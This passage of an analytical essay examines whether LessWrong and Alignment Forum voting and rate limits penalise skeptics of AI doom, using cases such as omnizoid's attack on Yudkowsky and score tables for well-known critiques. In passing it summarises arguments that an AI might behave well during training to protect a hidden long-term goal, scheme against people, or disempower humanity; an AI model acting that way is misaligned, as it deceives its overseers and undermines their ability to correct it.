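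Shah's account of his own motives supports this. He was discouraged from taking part mainly by the lack of people who thought as he did. He expected that critical comments from people who cared about precision and utility functions would probably not be useful to him, but that he would feel obliged to answer them. He already had colleagues in Berkeley who understood his view. He also knew of machine-learning researchers who cared about safety but deliberately ignored viewpoint X because arguing with it seemed unproductive. Moderators don't have to reject people like these, because they never submit anything.

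Viewpoint X is mostly about how to do research, so someone could reject all five of its features and still think AI will probably kill everyone. A rough map of the field that circulated on LessWrong several years later included such a group, whose members thought doom more likely than not but for different reasons from MIRI's. But the same map put the researchers around MIRI at the pessimistic end, so a forum that favors their methods will tend to host more pessimists. Shah's complaint is closest to that of the critics who reject LessWrong's way of reasoning, and it shows that even an insider in good standing could feel outnumbered.

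He stayed, and when the other user encouraged him to keep posting so that his ideas were at least "out there", he said he planned to. He was also one of the eight people who could promote other authors' posts, so at least one curator openly disagreed with the dominant view. The team included *Value Learning* among its four recommended introductions to the field, only one of which came from MIRI.

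### Which skeptics are there?

An author's profile on the Alignment Forum lists their posts and karma but doesn't reveal how the posts got there. For five people known for doubting the most pessimistic arguments, or for holding more moderate views, this is what the record supports:

| Person | On the forum | How their posts got there |
|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | The *Value Learning* series; the power to promote others' posts | Directly, as a member |
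| Paul Christiano | The *Iterated Amplification* series, one of the four recommended introductions | Almost certainly directly |
| Quintin Pope | Several critiques of pessimistic arguments, plus technical research | Directly or by promotion |
| Nora Belrose | Two posts, one of them a critique written with Pope | Directly or by promotion |
| Boaz Barak | A skeptical essay written with Ben Edelman | Probably by promotion from LessWrong |

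The presence of Shah and Christiano on the forum is weak evidence that it admits dissent. Both have spent years on alignment, and before the forum opened, its team arranged for established researchers to write introductory series. Christiano is more optimistic than Yudkowsky but takes the danger from AI very seriously.

Pope is a better test, because his forum profile includes his detailed reply to a podcast in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. His LessWrong page shows that he published the reply in March 2023 as "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'". Three weeks later he published an essay arguing that human evolution provides no evidence that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable. Whoever put these posts on the forum did not think that attacking the founder of LessWrong by name disqualified a post. Pope may have become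 a member, since he also published the kind of technical research that members like to promote, but his posts alone can't show that he did.

The profile of Belrose, an interpretability researcher, lists two posts. One is a 2024 essay, written with Pope, against the argument that AI systems will probably scheme against people. The other estimates the chance of producing a working language model by guessing its internal numbers at random. She has 702 karma overall and 72 from the forum. Far fewer people can give forum karma, and much of her writing may never have appeared there, so the gap doesn't mean that researchers liked her work less.

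Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who now also works on alignment at OpenAI, seems to have come in through LessWrong. In November 2022, he and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over...* that AI would transform society without outwitting humanity and seizing control. The version on Barak's blog has a note that they had also posted it on LessWrong, but doesn't mention the Alignment Forum. They also included a disclaimer warning "the LessWrong audience" that the style would differ from what people there were used to. They probably published it on LessWrong, and someone then promoted it to the Alignment Forum.

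One reader took the essay seriously enough to reply at length, arguing that it had neglected two ways in which AI might become dangerous. In one, an AI with some arbitrary long-term goal would behave well during training so that the training didn't change its goal. Edelman thanked the reader and agreed that this was possible in principle, but thought it very hard to judge how likely it was without closer comparisons to existing systems. He found it harder to accept a scenario that required people and businesses to ignore the danger the reader was describing.

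The experience did not put Barak off LessWrong. He was still publishing there in January 2026, and had written there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book whose title bluntly states the pessimistic view. His LessWrong page doesn't show which of his later posts reached the Alignment Forum, so it is unclear how many did.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, is also hard to classify. He has more than 10,000 karma on LessWrong, which gives his votes more weight there but doesn't show whether he is a member of the Alignment Forum. Alex Turner, another critic of some standard arguments for catastrophe, encouraged Pope and two others to publish a conversation that appears on Pope's forum profile, but that doesn't settle whether Turner is a member. Katja Grace has published a well-known set of objections to the case for AI risk, but they don't show whether she is a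 member either. It would be wrong to count any of the three as excluded, or as proof that the forum welcomes skeptics.

So the forum does carry dissent, including direct attacks on Yudkowsky's arguments. But Pope, Belrose and Barak all accept that AI safety is a serious subject, and all do technical work that people in the field respect. Their example shows that the forum admits people who are optimistic about the risk, but it is little guide to how the forum would treat someone who thought the whole subject was a mistake. The founders never intended the forum to serve such people.

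They were also easy to notice, because a critique by an established researcher starts an argument on LessWrong, which brings it to members' attention. Even a good critique by an unknown author may start no argument. The curator who admitted to promoting posts haphazardly was also unsure whether they had ever promoted one that they "didn't already know about before it was posted". Since 2021, unknown authors have at least been able to request a decision through the queue.

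## What do people say who were voted down for dissenting, and do their cases hold up?

Users have complained since at least 2012 that LessWrong punishes dissent. Most of them don't name a post or comment, so nobody can check their claims. The posts and comments they do name usually contain something besides the dissenting opinion that could have annoyed readers.

### An attack on Yudkowsky

In August 2023 omnizoid, who writes the blog *Bentham's Bulldog*, published *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* on LessWrong. He had once greatly admired Yudkowsky but come to think Yudkowsky talked nonsense about almost every subject omnizoid knew well. He wrote that Yudkowsky misunderstood philosophers who think consciousness is more than physical, defended an unreasonable theory of how to make decisions, and was far too confident in his views about animal consciousness.

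One reader recorded the post's score as −9 after 63 votes, and another recorded it as −24 after 75. If the −9 came earlier, the next 12 votes lowered the score by 15 points. The reader who saw −24 estimated that 40 to 44 percent of the voters had liked the post, but that only follows if upvotes and downvotes had similar average weights. Forty upvotes averaging 1.5 points and 35 downvotes averaging 2.4 would also produce −24, even though most of the voters would have liked the post.

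Many commenters agreed with part of the post. Several called Yudkowsky overconfident, and some shared omnizoid's view about animals. But they disliked how omnizoid had written the post. It opened with a quotation about the linguist Noam Chomsky, whom a critic had accused of lying for fun, but it never accused Yudkowsky of lying. One reader called the post "mostly deceptive" for this reason. Another complained that omnizoid spent more words on outrage than on argument. A third had expected from the title to read about failed predictions but found only philosophy. omnizoid soon admitted that the tone was "not ideal" and changed much of it.

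Readers also thought some of his arguments were wrong, but in one case it is hard to tell error from dissent. In a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is almost never wrong offers you two boxes. One holds a small sum. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky would take only that box, while omnizoid would take both. One reader told omnizoid that people who take both were "definitely not in a good company", and another pointed out that about three-quarters of decision theorists do. LessWrong's readers may be right, but anyone who voted omnizoid down for this was voting him down for holding the standard professional view.

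omnizoid published the same post on the EA Forum, where it stood at +57 after 106 votes. The quality and tone were the same on both sites, so the difference must come from the readers. One EA Forum user thought that nearly everyone on LessWrong respected Yudkowsky, even if they disagreed with him, while some people on the EA Forum were happy to see him "taken down a peg or two". LessWrong's users have also read far more about Yudkowsky's theory of decisions, so they may simply have noticed more mistakes. The comparison shows that the audience matters a great deal, but not which of the two audiences judged the post fairly.

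It is also weak evidence about skepticism of AI risk, because omnizoid was attacking Yudkowsky, the community's founder, rather than the pessimistic view of AI. He called AI "a genuine risk" and thought Yudkowsky had probably done more good than harm by warning people about it.

### The limit that followed

The downvotes limited omnizoid to one comment every few days. In *The commenting restrictions on LessWrong seem bad*, he complained that he couldn't answer objections, even under his upvoted posts, and blamed the limit on his controversial views.

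One user replied that the problem was omnizoid's repeating arguments that regular readers had dismissed years ago, not his views. This user said the site would respond the same way to someone who thought the philosopher John Searle had proved that AI could never be dangerous. Another user rejected this explanation and said that people had obviously voted the post down because it was "bashing Yudkowsky". A more moderate critic of the voters thought they had been "pretty tribalistic", but added that omnizoid was just as quick to treat his opponents as crazy.

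A reader said the title alone tempted them to strong-downvote the post, whoever it was about. Another user replied by suggesting that most people would have ignored a similar attack on Jesus, and that it would have scored between zero and a dozen points. People opened omnizoid's post because they cared about Yudkowsky, and it disappointed them. So a bad post about something readers care about can score much lower than an equally bad post about something they don't, and its author may also lose the ability to reply.

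Raemon endorsed the limit, saying that omnizoid had "argued poorly about a topic that we've covered a lot", and in an inflammatory way. Raemon conceded that people got more downvotes on tribal subjects and wished they didn't. Raemon had tried to set the thresholds so that tribal downvoting alone wouldn't lead to excessive limits, and mostly agreed with the results after looking through a month of limits. Raemon also removed the last two rules that restricted people's comments on their own posts, but the list of rules dated January 2025 describes three limits that apply there.

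Tone seems to be the best explanation for omnizoid's score. Even sympathetic readers complained about it, and he agreed with them. His opinion of Yudkowsky probably made things worse, because a needlessly rude post about somebody else would have offended fewer people. One user advised him to write separate posts on each of the three subjects first. The user reasoned that if readers came to agree with him on those, he could use them as evidence against Yudkowsky, and if they didn't, he couldn't hope to persuade them that Yudkowsky was often wrong. The advice is sensible, but following it would mean winning three other arguments before criticizing Yudkowsky.

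### Complaints without examples

In 2012, six years before LessWrong introduced strong votes, a user accused the site of "soft censorship". At the time, users could cast at most four downvotes in total for each point of karma they had, and this user needed 413 more points to cast any. The user believed that this rule put a high-karma elite in control, and that the Sequences and the site's expected way of talking kept out everyone except people with one narrow type of personality.

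Another user answered that the limit existed to stop trolls from voting everything down, and that LessWrong had adapted its voting system from Reddit's public code. They also asked whether a limit on upvotes would have counted as proof of control by an elite too. If it would, no voting system could have satisfied the critic. The critic didn't identify any comment that voters had treated unfairly. A user who made a similar early complaint had called Yudkowsky an apostle and the "prophet of the Singularity God", and someone replied that the underlying argument wasn't bad but that the insults would stop people from noticing it.

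These complaints predate both weighted votes and the current automatic limits. Giving everyone an equal vote might make LessWrong fairer, but it wouldn't end the belief that voters punish dissent.

A later essay on LessWrong argued that upvotes had turned it into a popularity contest. The essay predicted that readers would reward posts they agreed with, let unpopular ones languish, and give established users too much credit. These predictions are plausible, but they would apply equally to any site with votes, and the author gave no example of a good post that had suffered. One reader strengthened the argument by comparing voters with judges, who train for years, hear a case over hours or days, and still have to step aside when it involves their own interests. LessWrong's voters, the reader argued, decide in a few minutes, often when tired and after seeing other people's scores, and nobody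 asks them to step aside from disputes about their own beliefs.

A user called j made the same charge in stronger terms, writing that the karma system "seems to bully people into conforming" and that some Reddit forums were more objective. Several people asked for examples. Shankar Sivarajan warned j not to give any, because examples of truly unpopular views would attract strong downvotes and probably a rate limit. In his experience, it was safe to offer views that readers enjoy disagreeing with, which let them feel tolerant. Someone else replied that if Sivarajan listed his own downvoted comments, they would be ones where he was "being an ass". Sivarajan then reported that he couldn't answer, partly because of that person's downvotes.

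Sivarajan's warning may explain why complaints so often lack examples, but people who have no examples could also use it as an excuse. By contrast, a commenter in the same discussion said that whenever they posted thoughts on alignment, readers upvoted the comment but marked it as wrong, which was much more encouraging than being downvoted. This is how the team hoped agreement voting would work.

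### People who doubt that AI will kill everyone

The complaints so far have little to do with AI risk, but in 2023 a user who rejected the pessimistic view of it compared LessWrong to a Mormon congregation. The user was defending someone else who felt censored, and wrote that anyone who came into an "echo chamber of doom" and criticized its leader should expect the believers to shun them. The user also thought that requests for a more careful tone were just a polite form of religious discipline.

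The user argued that an AI trained on human writing would learn about empathy, and that people who expected it to be malevolent had read too much science fiction. Another user patiently explained that most pessimists don't expect malevolence. They worry that an AI would be indifferent to people and "steamroll" them while pursuing some other goal. This reply was not new, and a skeptic who had read the case for pessimism would have tried to answer it in advance. A regular reader could therefore have downvoted the user's argument without any loyalty to Yudkowsky. But the user had also said that humans mostly ignore chimpanzees, and expected a superintelligence to ignore humans in the same way. This begins to answer the worry about indifference, though the user didn't explain it enough.

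More recent optimists have had a better reception, at least in the replies. In November 2025 a researcher named Adrià published *Alignment will happen by default; what's next?* on LessWrong. He argued that existing AI models had shown no serious tendency towards taking over and that aligning them was turning out to be easier than expected. Simon Lermen disagreed in a long comment, and the two then debated the question in *Will we get alignment by default*. Adrià argued that people could use each generation of AI to help align the next one. Lermen replied that humanity might get only one chance and that current methods were too weak to rely on.

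The long rebuttal to Adrià's post shows that a person can tell LessWrong's readers that their central problem is mostly solving itself and still get a serious answer. It doesn't prove that voters liked the post, since people also rebut posts they dislike. Adrià's arguments were about how particular AI systems behave, and his title didn't insult anybody.

### Raemon's account of good and bad dissent

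In *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, Raemon answers the complaint directly. Raemon would be "quite worried" if people were often losing karma just for disagreeing with the consensus, and thinks that it happens sometimes but is not usually what is going on. The community has biases, according to Raemon, but how they affect a comment depends on how good it is:

| | Fits the consensus | Goes against the consensus |
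|---|---|---|
| Low quality | Usually somewhat upvoted; heavily upvoted if it is funny or especially moving | Usually somewhat downvoted; heavily downvoted if it is rude |
| High quality | Usually "pretty upvoted" | Usually heavily upvoted |

Raemon adds that dissenting posts of medium quality tend to get a modest positive score, and cites two very popular critiques, by Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, as evidence that readers enjoy good ones. Having looked at the voting patterns, Raemon believes that people who complain have usually argued badly or repeated old arguments without answering the standard replies, and thinks voters are right to downvote such posts. Raemon accepts that it is fair to ask whether weak posts on the popular side deserve their upvotes, but basically trusts the karma system to identify what there should be less of.

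Raemon concedes more here than it may seem, by describing stance bias as the usual result for weak comments. Two equally weak comments can get scores on opposite sides of zero because of the opinions in them. Raemon does deny that good dissent suffers, and even suggests that it does better than good agreement.

Voting by agreement matters most for beginners, because most people write something weak before they write something good. Suppose two newcomers each write three weak comments, and readers give a net +2 to each comment they agree with and −2 to each one they don't. The newcomer who agrees with them now has 6 karma and is no longer subject to the default limits, which apply below 5. The one who disagrees has −6 and may write only one comment a day and one post every two weeks. Either might have gone on to write something excellent, but the dissenter gets far fewer attempts.

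The user shminux, whom the software also sometimes limits, offered the same double standard as practical advice. In shminux's experience, readers tolerate even silly views if the writer is respectful and charitable, but the argument has to be tighter and clearer the further the view is from the local mainstream. People who agree with the mainstream can argue less carefully. shminux compared this with scientific papers, where writers first show that they know the position they are about to attack.

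Yudkowsky's argument about well-kept gardens gives a reason to treat weak dissent more harshly than weak agreement, since readers stop to answer a dull objection but soon forget a dull comment that repeats what everyone thinks. The objection is also more likely to be false if the consensus is correct. But these reasons justify favoring the consensus only to the extent that it is right. If the community is wrong, treating weak dissent more harshly will reward careless statements of the mistake and discourage clumsy corrections.

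Inoffensive comments can also be downvoted for being weak. In *Why am I getting downvoted on LessWrong*, a newcomer who had read the beginners' guides and tried to keep an open mind couldn't understand the downvotes. One reader called the newcomer's post "a big series of platitudes", too generic to be interesting, although the reader agreed with some of them. If the newcomer had been attacking the pessimistic view, the same score might have looked like punishment for dissent.

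### Who decides that a critique is weak?

Raemon's account is hard to test with LessWrong's votes, because the people who judge whether a critique is good are mostly the people it criticizes. Someone can always say that a downvoted critique was weak and an upvoted one was strong.

If LessWrong's readers saw ten good skeptical posts, they might recognize the quality of six and upvote them heavily, but think they had found a flaw in each of the other four and downvote those. Anyone who relied on the readers' judgments would then find that every strong skeptical post had done well and every weak one badly. This would fit Raemon's table perfectly, even though readers had downvoted four good posts.

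This can happen without dishonesty, because confident readers look harder for mistakes in arguments against their own view. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, which tries to explain why some people have become more hopeful, concedes that their reasons "seem lacking" to someone who thinks catastrophe likely. Such a person worries that long training in pursuit of distant goals will produce an AI with bad goals of its own, and the fact that current models are nice and can do some moral philosophy doesn't address that worry. This is a fair objection, but an optimist may think the behavior of real systems is better evidence than a theory about future ones. Readers who disagree about this will rate the same post differently.

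bhauth's complaint, that readers had voted down a correct technical claim, is more useful than most in this respect, because an expert could check the claim. Raemon didn't say who was right. In a sarcastic list of tips, bhauth advised people not to state true facts unless enough readers already knew them, or else to add links to "vaguely related stuff", because readers would assume that the links supported the claim. If bhauth is right, the voters penalized a claim they couldn't verify, and nothing in the complaint suggests that they objected to bhauth's opinion of AI risk.

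In a discussion of an author whose posts attacking utilitarianism and excessive rationality had done badly, one user guessed that they could rewrite the author's points and get "massively agreement downvoted" without losing karma. Posting polite rewrites of voted-down comments about AI would be another good way to test whether the problem was tone rather than opinion. Someone would have to check that the arguments were the same, because a rewrite might also improve the reasoning.

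Having to change their style may also discourage people from contributing. One writer, who attended rationality meetups in Los Angeles and worked with advanced AI systems, described being "forcefully cast aside" by voters. The writer could have adopted the style that readers wanted but didn't enjoy it, and feared that having to use it would stop them from contributing at all.

### A similar complaint on the EA Forum

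Yarrow Bouchard, who thinks human-level AI is unlikely to arrive soon, has made one of the most specific complaints about downvotes, but it concerns the EA Forum. That site has a different audience, so what happened there can't show how LessWrong's voters behave.

Bouchard reported losing karma for giving standard definitions of machine learning terms, which anyone could look up, and for pointing out a methodological error in work by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Bouchard, the institute later acknowledged the error and revised its research. Bouchard also drew downvotes for more controversial claims that well-known AI researchers had made too, sometimes while citing them directly.

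The correction is better evidence than any in the LessWrong complaints, because the people whose work Bouchard had criticized accepted the point. But voters may have been reacting to Bouchard's tone rather than the stance. Bouchard admitted to sometimes sounding testy, but said this usually followed much ruder treatment from the other person. The person who got the definitions wrong, for example, had begun by accusing Bouchard of bad faith.

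Bouchard almost never downvotes a comment for poor reasoning. Bouchard argues that people who disagree about a subject also disagree about which arguments are good, so voting down bad reasoning will "statistically, amount to downvoting what you disagree with". This is the weak point in Raemon's defense, but Bouchard's argument goes a bit too far, because a site where nobody voted against bad arguments would have no way to deal with the cranks Raemon worries about.

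The user arguing with Bouchard thought Bouchard could avoid many downvotes by honestly showing readers that Bouchard didn't belong to a hostile group. The user said that most communities built around an ideology or a method treat outsiders this way, and mainly blamed "the LEAST thoughtful 25%" of voters. They weren't defending this, but accepted that it could make someone lose karma even when they were correct. The user also suspected that people on LessWrong used the disagree button better, since unpopular opinions there often received upvotes along with disagreement, and suggested checking this with the sites' public data.

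Bouchard had found that people who argued at length were easier to persuade than the votes suggested. By Bouchard's recollection, three of about five such opponents over two months had changed their minds in some significant way. Bouchard also asked the other user, whose posts did well, to imagine arguing just as carefully from a new anonymous account that human-level AI was far off, and predicted that this account would earn much less karma per post. It probably would, but partly because nobody would recognize the author. A fair test would need a second anonymous account arguing just as carefully that human-level AI was close.

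## How have well-known critiques of pessimistic views scored?

Defenders of LessWrong's voters usually answer complaints by naming critiques that scored well. Raemon named Holden Karnofsky's and Paul Christiano's. When one user remarked that people got a lot further on the site by promoting fears about AI than by dismissing them, another linked to a post in which Matthew Barnett and a co-author offered to bet against anyone who expected advanced AI very soon. That post had more than three times the karma of any other published that day. Critics of the site can answer with critiques that scored badly, such as omnizoid's attack on Yudkowsky. Both sides can keep adding examples, so it helps to choose a selection rule first and then see which critiques meet it.

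### The record since 2012

GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, ranks each year's posts by karma. The table below draws on its lists for 2012, when the first famous critique appeared, and for 2022 to 2025, the years since Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin". It includes posts from each year's top 50 that mainly argue against the pessimistic view, a common argument for it, the reliability of its leading advocates, or the expectation that AI will soon transform the world. It also includes four critiques that missed the top 50 but often come up in this debate. The last column gives each post's place in the annual review, from *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*.

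| Post | What it argues | Karma | Comments | Rank in its year | Annual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" (May 2012) | Donors should not fund Yudkowsky's institute, and developers could make AI a tool instead of an agent | 330 | 1,274 | 3rd | None held |
| Matthew Barnett and a co-author, bet against short timelines (2022) | People who expect advanced AI very soon should put money on it | Under 261 | – | Below 50th | Not placed |
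| Jotto999, "Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records" (May 2022) | Yudkowsky claims skill at forecasting without a record that anyone can check | 338 | 112 | 27th | 133rd |
| Paul Christiano, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (June 2022) | The danger is real, but Yudkowsky is far too sure of disaster | 898 | 223 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Alex Turner, "Reward is not the optimization target" (July 2022) | Training an AI with rewards need not make it want reward | 375 | 123 | 18th | 5th |
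| "DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments" (August 2022) | Team members accept some of Yudkowsky's arguments and reject others | 395 | 37 | 15th | 116th |
| Katja Grace, "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (October 2022) | The standard case for catastrophe has gaps at several steps | 371 | 124 | 20th | 18th |
| Matthew Barnett, "Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria" (February 2023) | A book by Yudkowsky is wrong about one of its main examples, Japan's monetary policy | 377 | 60 | 16th | 113th |
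| Quintin Pope, "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'" (March 2023) | What we know about how neural networks learn undercuts Yudkowsky's main arguments | 364 | 233 | 19th | 87th |
| titotal, "When do 'brains beat brawn' in Chess?" (June 2023) | A much smarter player can still lose if it starts with too few pieces | 325 | 106 | 32nd | 199th |
| omnizoid, "Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong" (August 2023) | Yudkowsky is overconfident and mistaken about several subjects in philosophy | −24 | – | Far below 50th | Not placed |
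| Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (2024) | The large number of possible scheming AIs is no reason to expect one | Under 267 | – | Below 50th | – |
| Alex Turner, "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong" (2024) | Several standard arguments misunderstand how training works | Under 267 | – | Below 50th | – |
| Thane Ruthenis, "A Bear Case" (March 2025) | Today's kind of language model will not lead to human-level AI | 377 | 163 | 21st | Pending |
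| lc, "Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit" (March 2025) | New models improve more on tests than in real use | 359 | 87 | 31st | Pending |
| titotal, "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models" (June 2025) | The forecast behind a famous scenario uses a poorly justified growth curve | 372 | 40 | 22nd | Pending |

A dash marks a missing figure. GreaterWrong's lists don't mark which posts the staff curated. They give the number of comments but not the number of votes, so a score of 370 could come from almost universal mild approval or from a divided vote in which the author's supporters outweighed opponents. The table leaves out borderline cases, such as John Wentworth's short post on one assumption where he differs from Yudkowsky, which ranked 42nd in 2024.

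A post can miss the top 50 and still rank high. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* counts 6,264 posts written that year, so 50th place was in the top 1 percent. A post with 161 points came about 201st, in the top 4 percent. Turner's 2024 post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, probably did about as well. According to its podcast page, LessWrong's podcast covers curated posts and those with at least 125 karma, so Turner's score was between 125 and 266 unless the staff had curated the post. Boaz Barak's "Six Thoughts on AI Safety" had 91 points in about June 2025 and ranked 199th for the year to date. If people were posting at the previous year's pace, that put it in the top tenth.

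By this standard, only omnizoid's post clearly failed. But a table of well-known critiques will contain few failures however people vote, because a critique that gets three points and quickly drops out of view doesn't become well known.

### Why a score of 330 was better in 2012

Karnofsky's 330 points and titotal's 372 are not directly comparable, because high-ranking posts scored much lower in 2012 than in recent years. The 50th-highest post of the year had 101 points in 2012, 261 in 2022 and 304 in 2025. Karnofsky's post ranked third in GreaterWrong's 2012 list, but with the same score it would have ranked only 40th in the 2025 list.

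The site has more readers than it used to, and votes are no longer all worth one point. As regular users gain karma, their votes count for more, so the same people can give a post more points each year without liking it any better.

Older posts benefit from this too, since people still read and vote on them. Karnofsky's post had 316 points in one copy of the list, 323 in a later one and 330 in another. But these extra points don't make up the difference. In a copy of GreaterWrong's all-time list from about 2024, Christiano's post is second, just behind "AGI Ruin", and Karnofsky's is not in the top 50. Comparing posts within their own year removes most of this distortion, and by that measure the two critiques did about equally well. Karnofsky's was far ahead of the next most popular post of May 2012, which had 136 points.

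### What the successful critics accepted

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, was a good place to donate. He planned to attend the Singularity Summit that year and encouraged others to go.

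Two years later he set out his reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Readers praised his tone, and one was "blown away" by how eloquent and unconfrontational he was and thought the institute should hire him. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, replied that Karnofsky's objections were generally either correct, especially about its past competence, or ones it had failed to answer clearly in writing. Yudkowsky's reply earned 152 points, less than half as many as the critique.

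Readers were less impressed by Karnofsky's main technical idea, that an AI could work like a map program, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to you. Several objected that people might follow a brilliant plan without understanding it and cause the disaster themselves. A system administrator wrote that he routinely built programs to answer questions and, once they were reliable, let them act on their own because that saved him work. AI companies have since done much the same with language models. LessWrong's voters gave the critique one of the year's highest scores even though many of them rejected its best-known technical argument, and they seem to have been right to reject it.

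Christiano took even more care to show what he accepted. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) begins with a list of 19 agreements, the first of which is that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He later said he put them first partly so that nobody would think he was saying everything was fine. Asked about the urgency of Yudkowsky's tone, he put the risk of losing control in this way at about 20 percent, rather than 99.99 percent. Most people outside the field would call someone with that estimate a pessimist.

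Christiano also spoke for a large part of the field. A reviewer in the 2022 annual review treated him and Yudkowsky as representatives of two camps, and put most of the safety researchers at AI companies in Christiano's. His post's 898 points, against 929 for "AGI Ruin", show that LessWrong's readers were divided about how bad things were, but not how they would treat someone from outside both camps.

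The other critics of 2022 had similar credentials. Turner and the DeepMind team worked on alignment for a living. Two months after her counterarguments, Grace published "Let's think about slowing down AI", which came fifth in GreaterWrong's list for 2022. Readers could take her objections as an attempt to improve the case for worrying, and many would have been glad that someone on their own side had identified the weak points.

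Length is a poorer guide to success. GreaterWrong estimates that Pope's objections take 39 minutes to read and Grace's 34, but Barnett's note on Yudkowsky's book takes two. Barnett and omnizoid both questioned Yudkowsky's reliability in 2023, but Barnett's post scored about 400 points higher. Barnett made one factual claim that readers could check and stated it in the title. omnizoid made sweeping claims about Yudkowsky's whole career, in a tone he later regretted. Barnett was also an established user, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone, but loyalty to Yudkowsky can't easily explain the gap.

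Pope's post is the best evidence that LessWrong's readers will upvote someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely. It got 364 points, while a link to Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, posted eight days later, got 294. The link got more comments (297 against 233), so readers were not simply upvoting whatever caused the most argument.

### Critics without a reputation

The day after Karnofsky's critique appeared, people were already citing it as proof that LessWrong welcomed dissent. One user objected that it proved much less, because others had made the same criticisms before but lacked Karnofsky's reputation, so their posts had stayed in the less prominent Discussion section and almost nobody had noticed them. The user added that even Karnofsky had waited a long time before giving his opinion. The user thought the community mostly suppressed dissent by ignoring it, and that dissenters got attention,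 along with downvotes, only after they grew frustrated and broke the rules of politeness.

The user didn't name the neglected posts and got some facts wrong. They cited, as evidence of bias, a comment with almost 800 replies that the editors hadn't promoted, but the replies belonged to the post above it, and the editors couldn't promote comments anyway. Others pointed to critical posts that had done well. One regular user reported getting upvotes for criticizing popular beliefs, including the idea that an AI would rapidly make itself far more intelligent.

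But another reader, who wasn't complaining, supported part of the objection. This reader thought Karnofsky's points came up on the site quite often, and that his post was popular because it was a great summary of what people already believed. If so, the post must have succeeded in May 2012 because of how well he put the ideas, who he was, or both, rather than because they were new.

On the same day, a user called Paul Crowley reposted Karnofsky's objections separately, apparently so that people could discuss each one. The first three scored 12, 18 and 8 points, while the original had more than 300. Everyone knew that the arguments were Karnofsky's, and most people who liked them had presumably just upvoted the original, so the gap isn't evidence that his name earned the extra points. The reposts show that a score is a poor measure of an argument, because it depends so much on where and when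 the argument appears.

The issue came up again ten years later, in the comments on Christiano's post. One commenter said they had privately written a list of disagreements with "AGI Ruin", much of which matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did. Someone answered that Yudkowsky himself was the reason, saying he had written at length about how useless other people's work was and that everyone except a few familiar figures like Christiano had concluded they should keep quiet. Another user said that Yudkowsky's critics had to meet a much higher standard than his supporters to get a hearing.

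The commenter with the private list gave a different reason. They had expected "AGI Ruin" to be bleak, were relieved that it contained no new obstacles, and became more optimistic after reading it. Another reader guessed that most people stayed quiet for ordinary reasons, such as doubting that they had anything to add, and thought LessWrong was pretty good at showing that it valued careful criticism. Each explanation probably applies to some people, but Yudkowsky's manner could easily have discouraged unknown critics more than established ones.

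Critics don't need to be famous to rank highly. The pseudonymous titotal, a persistent critic of the pessimists, reached the top 50 in both 2023 and 2025, and Jotto999 also reached it with a complaint about Yudkowsky's boasting. Reputation does help critics get read, though. Christiano could write in a style he admitted was rambling and still count on people to read to the end, while an unknown critic has to persuade people to start reading.

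### Slower progress or no catastrophe?

The three critiques from 2025 suggest that skepticism about when advanced AI will arrive does well on LessWrong. One called recent AI progress "mostly like bullshit" and scored higher than all but 30 of the year's posts. The critiques argue that advanced AI will take longer to arrive than many people on LessWrong expect, or that a forecast of its arrival is unsound. None of them mainly argues that advanced AI would be safe.

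Someone can believe this and still be a pessimist. In 2022 lc, who wrote the post about bullshit, published "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", which came third that year. Ruthenis expects language models to stall but worries about whatever replaces them. For them, slow progress is good news because it leaves more time to solve the problem. Readers who share their fears can upvote the argument without giving up any important belief, and may be relieved to hear it.

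lc's evidence came from a company that used language models to find security flaws, where newer models had helped less than their test scores suggested. It was a fair report in March 2025 but soon became out of date. Ten months later "AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days", a post about previously unknown flaws in one of the internet's basic security programs, scored 358 points, one fewer than lc's.

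Posts arguing that catastrophe itself is unlikely have become rare in the yearly top 50. The latest in the table to argue that humanity's chances are better than pessimists think and reach the top 50 are Pope's objections and titotal's chess experiment, both from the first half of 2023. No comparable post made the 2024 list. In 2025 the announcement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came fourth and a collection of endorsements came 11th, but no critical review of the book reached the top 50, and neither did Adrià's argument that alignment would happen by default.

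The pattern continued into 2026. Judging by their titles, none of the 50 most popular posts up to late May argued that the risk was small. Yudkowsky's "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction" was second, with 700 points, and "Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me" was third, with 670. Readers still upvoted some dissent on other subjects. "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It" came tenth, even though the site's users are unusually fond of forecasting.

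This could mean that voters have become less receptive to optimists. It could equally mean that optimists write fewer posts for LessWrong or that their arguments have become less convincing as AI has improved. The rankings alone don't show which explanation is right, but in one case voters were clearly not to blame.

### A rejection that stayed off the site

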